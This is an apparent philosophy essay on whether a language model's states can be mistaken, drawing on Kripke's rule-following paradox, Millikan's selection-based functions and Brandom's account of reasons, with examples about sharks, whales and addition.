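Even if training has given some of a model's internal states functions, it isn't obvious what kind of "ought" those functions involve. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but nobody blames a heart for stopping. Similarly, if a state in a model ought to respond to fish and fails to, it's unclear whether the state is mistaken in the way a belief can be.

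### Four ways to get "fish" wrong

Suppose a model completes "A shark is a kind of" with "whale", when the right word is "fish". The model usually writes "fish" after such openings, so the output is unusual. But that alone does not make it wrong, just as a river that usually floods in April does not make a mistake when it floods in May.

The loss measures the model's error. If the training text has "fish" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss on it is about 1.61. But one can calculate a distance from any target. The same formula gives a model trained on English a high loss on a Finnish poem, and it would be odd to conclude that the model had failed at Finnish. *Norms of Intentionality*, a paper on the theory of mental content, makes a similar point by comparing a plastic spoon with a broken mousetrap. Both fall equally short of the standards for a good mousetrap, but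 only the mousetrap is defective, because the standards don't apply to the spoon.

A function would explain why a standard applies. If training kept a state because it separated fish from whales, the state fails to perform its function when it classifies a shark as a whale.

Following a rule takes more than having a function. A biology student who writes "whale" can recognise that the answer breaks a rule she accepts, and she can take it back. Her teacher can also ask for her reasons. None of this applies to a mousetrap, though it has a function. A rule must also be possible to break. In Ramana, Steve and John's *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Steve recalls a lecture by the philosopher Peter Railton about an old solitaire program that snapped illegally placed cards back. Such a program plausibly contains no norms, because it leaves no choice but to obey.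 Similarly, if a developer blocked every token except "fish" at this point in the sentence, the model would never get it wrong, but it would not be following a rule about sharks.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke developed an argument from Wittgenstein's later work that threatens the idea of following a rule even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out as follows. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus:

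x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic accepts your memory and your arithmetic, and even allows you to know every fact about your past thoughts and behaviour, but asks which of those facts made it true that you meant plus. You might cite a general instruction that you learned at school, but its words can also be interpreted in non-standard ways, so the same question arises about what you meant by them.

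A natural reply is that you were disposed to answer 125. Kripke had three objections:

- Some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, so your dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers.
- People have dispositions to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fixed what she meant, she would mean some other function and 28 would be correct.
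- A disposition concerns what you will say, whereas meaning plus concerns what you should say.

Simon Blackburn answered the objection about large numbers by comparing people to a glass, which is fragile even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without changing its nature, but that a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add large enough numbers.

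A network's tendency to write "fish" after certain openings is a disposition too, so it can't determine what the network ought to write. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, compare training data to the finite history of use in Kripke's argument. They tested networks on addition and found that accuracy was nearly perfect up to the lengths in the training data but collapsed on longer numbers. They also gave existing models an explicit procedure for adding one pair of digits at a time. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but only 39 per cent of 35-digit ones. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct record of the steps.

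Unlike Barman and colleagues, I doubt that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse on longer numbers. The same sceptical question would arise for a model that got every sum right at every length anyone tried. And if a model fails at 35 digits, we can't tell from its answers alone whether it is adding badly, as most people would in their heads, or computing some other function well.

### Whether a training history picks out one rule

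The same training history can fit two rules. Suppose a state of the model has been useful because it responds to fish. One rule is that it should respond to fish. Another is that it should respond to fish in texts written before 2040 and to whales in texts written after that. All the training text comes from before 2040, so the two rules agree on every example, and the losses and final weights are the same under both.

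Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that a history of selection can still favour one rule over others that fit the same past behaviour. A male hoverfly intercepts passing females by turning through an angle that depends on where the female's image falls on his retina and how fast it moves. If the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he subtracts a tenth of the speed from the position, which gives 50, and turns through the difference between that and 180, which is 130 degrees. If no female has ever produced an image moving clockwise at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, every successful chase also fits a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the male stays put in that range.

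Millikan answers that conforming to the quoverfly rule does not explain why hoverflies caught females. The explanation is no weaker without the rule's extra clause, just as a red, fur-lined coat keeps its owner warm because of the fur, not the color. The simpler rule would remain the hoverfly's rule even if all hoverflies had a blind spot in that range, so a whole species can get something wrong. A theory based on dispositions cannot easily allow that. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare extend the answer to arithmetic: following quus does not explain why our predecessors survived.

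Learning can create new purposes in the same way. A rat that falls ill after eating soap avoids the taste of soap from then on. According to Millikan, avoiding it becomes one of the rat's biological purposes even if no rat had eaten soap before, because the rat inherited a general mechanism for avoiding whatever made it ill.

For a model, this rules out the clause about 2040, because that clause did nothing to make the state useful in training. Millikan admits that this requires assuming that nature itself distinguishes real properties from artificial combinations. Without that assumption, the clause would not count as an addition to a simpler rule. David Lewis relied on a similar assumption when he called quadding "worse by a disjunction" than adding. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. A theory that prefers natural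 groups might also pick the wrong group for the word "fish", because the smallest complete branch of the evolutionary tree that contains both sharks and herrings also contains whales and people.

Millikan's test also helps less when neither rule is just the other with an unnecessary clause added. "Respond to fish" and "respond to what writers call fish" are both fairly simple, and they call for different responses to the training data wherever writers make mistakes.

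A function acquired in training might determine whether a wrong answer to a long sum is a failure, but only with evidence about the network's mechanism. If training retained one procedure that adds each pair of digits and carries, the procedure persisted because it adds, and a wrong answer when adding 35-digit numbers is a failure. If training retained a collection of shortcuts for short numbers, long sums may play no part in explaining why any of the shortcuts persisted. The model would then give a wrong answer to a long sum even though none of its parts had failed to perform their functions.

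### Norms that do not guide anyone

Some philosophers object to the idea that content depends on norms. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss assume that such norms would have to guide thinkers. But to follow a norm deliberately, a thinker must already have thoughts with content, so explaining content by norms is either circular or leads to an infinite regress.

*Norms of Intentionality* replies that the norms apply to the states, not to the thinker. In its example, Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for changing the city. The two sheets happen to be identical. Where they differ from the actual streets, Joe's map is wrong, but José's plan is not. Neither sheet tries to comply with anything. Even if Joe had a good reason to draw the map badly, such as wanting to lose a bet, it would still be a bad map.

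If this is right, a model can have norms without understanding them or caring about them. The "ought" also doesn't imply that anything good happens. The paper points out that a torture machine works as it should, in this sense, when it tortures people.

This "ought" may be too thin to be normative. The paper contrasts it with "If one's aim is to harass the neighbors, one ought to play music loudly", which only means that loud music is effective, whereas saying that a chair ought not to collapse means accepting a standard for the chair. But a defender of selected-effects functions can remove the "ought" from claims about function too, by saying that earlier activations of a state helped prediction because they marked fish, and that this one has not marked a fish. That describes only history, which may be all a theory of error needs.

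The paper itself gives a reason to doubt that history is enough to give something a purpose. In a deflationary spiral, low share prices frighten people into spending less, which keeps share prices low. The low level persists because of its effects, but staying low is not the stock market's purpose. The paper suggests that a purpose arises when something persists because it promotes a real or perceived good. Hearts meet this condition because pumping is good for the animal. A lower loss mainly benefits developers and users, so on this view a model's purposes would be more like a hammer's than a heart's.

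In their dialogue, Ramana and colleagues consider whether something could have a purpose without anyone benefiting. John proposes that a thing has a purpose if its shortest description includes what it was optimised for. For example, one can describe the weights of a network trained to play Go more briefly by stating how it was trained and for what, although much about them will still look random. On this proposal, an accidental copy of the network would have the same purpose. For a base model, however, the objective in the shortest description would presumably be predicting text, so the proposal does not obviously give the model a function that concerns fish.

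### A bridge where there was none

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, claim that models already meet the normativity condition on concepts, which requires a difference between applying a concept correctly and incorrectly. They discuss an experiment in which Templeton and colleagues found a pattern of activation in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

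Beckmann and Queloz give two reasons for calling this a misapplication. Some philosophers require only that third parties can assess how someone uses a concept, and people assess models during and after training. Others require a state to have the function of representing something, and Beckmann and Queloz follow Coelho Mollo and Millière in holding that training gives states such functions through selection.

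Assessment alone seems too weak a condition, since anyone can assess a spoon as a mousetrap without making that its function. The condition is more convincing when the assessment changes the model, as in preference training. The argument from selection explains how a state could be wrong, but only if training selected the state for representing the bridge and not for predicting words about it. The experiment cannot show this for pretraining on text, because the model had also learned from images and had post-training. Forcing the activation is also rather like holding down the test button on a fire alarm. The signal is false, but the alarm has not malfunctioned and does not have to detect an error.

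### Giving reasons and answering for them

That last point is decisive for the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom. Brandom explains meaning through the commitments and entitlements that speakers attribute to one another. If you say "That's a whale", you commit yourself to its being a mammal and lose your entitlement to call it a fish. Others can ask how you know, and if you have no good answer, you should withdraw the claim. The meaning of "whale" consists in such relations. A fire alarm, however reliable, doesn't make claims in this sense because it cannot defend or withdraw anything.

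*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* concludes that sophisticated behaviour alone can't make a model a participant in this practice, because participants need a normative standing that current models lack. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, credits models with norm-sensitivity but not norm-responsibility. A model is norm-sensitive because people can draw inferences from its answers and it adjusts when a user objects that the capital of Australia is Canberra, not Sydney. Norm-responsibility would also require the model to recognise a claim as its own and be accountable for it, but the model may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Leighton therefore assigns responsibility to the developers, the companies that deploy the model and the users who rely on it.

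Forgetting can't be the whole difference. A person with severe amnesia may repeat an error the next day, but is still answerable for it while speaking. Many systems now also keep notes between conversations. Leighton replies that retrieving a claim is not the same as owning it, and that an owner would recognise earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint and resolve any conflict with it. It seems that developers could build and test much of this. Leighton limits the verdict to current systems but also says that better training will not close the gap. These two claims are consistent only if the systems lack something like self-awareness, which Leighton does require.

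A base model is an even weaker candidate. Leighton attributes models' responsiveness to correction largely to preference training, which base models have not had. Given an objection, a base model may continue with an apology or equally with a furious denial, depending on how such exchanges tend to go.

Accountability does not solve Kripke's problem either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if people ought to make certain sounds in response to others, the pattern may still fit several interpretations. Kripke's own solution also appeals to a community. We say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker faces continuing correction, while a model under test faces only a frozen set of answers. That is true of a model tested on a benchmark, but less true of a deployed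 model whose developers retrain it on users' complaints.

### Whose standard it is

These accounts can disagree about a single sentence. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on the logs of whalers who classified whales as fish, then offers it to the public as a zoology tutor. The model writes "The whale is a fish."

| Source of the standard | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|
| The loss | A good prediction, because the logs contain many sentences like it |
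| The designers' aims | A mistake, because they wanted accurate zoology |
| The writers' norms | Correct, if "fish" means what the whalers meant by it |
| The users' corrections | A mistake that the model should withdraw |

The designers' aims and the users' corrections come from outside the model and can change while its weights stay the same. For example, a historian of whaling might accept the sentence that a zoology student rejects. The writers' norms are more closely tied to pretraining because they left traces in the text. An experienced whaler who corrected a novice's use of "fish" set a standard for using the word and also produced a sentence for the model to predict.

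But predicting how people follow a norm does not make the predictor subject to it. If a beginner at chess is about to make an illegal move, a spectator guessing the beginner's moves should guess that one, and the guess will be correct even though the move breaks the rules. Similarly, if a text reads like a confused pupil's essay, a base model may predict best by continuing "A shark is a kind of" with "whale".

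Now suppose someone at another board plays whatever moves the spectator guesses. The rules of chess apply to these moves, and an opponent can object to an illegal one. The person who agreed to play is responsible for the illegal move, while the spectator may not even know that this game is taking place. A company that presents a base model's continuations as answers is in much the same position as that player. If the model writes that a shark is a kind of whale, the answer is false and the company ought to correct it. This does not show that any state inside the network is mistaken, because the network may have classified the shark correctly and used that classification to predict what a confused pupil would write.
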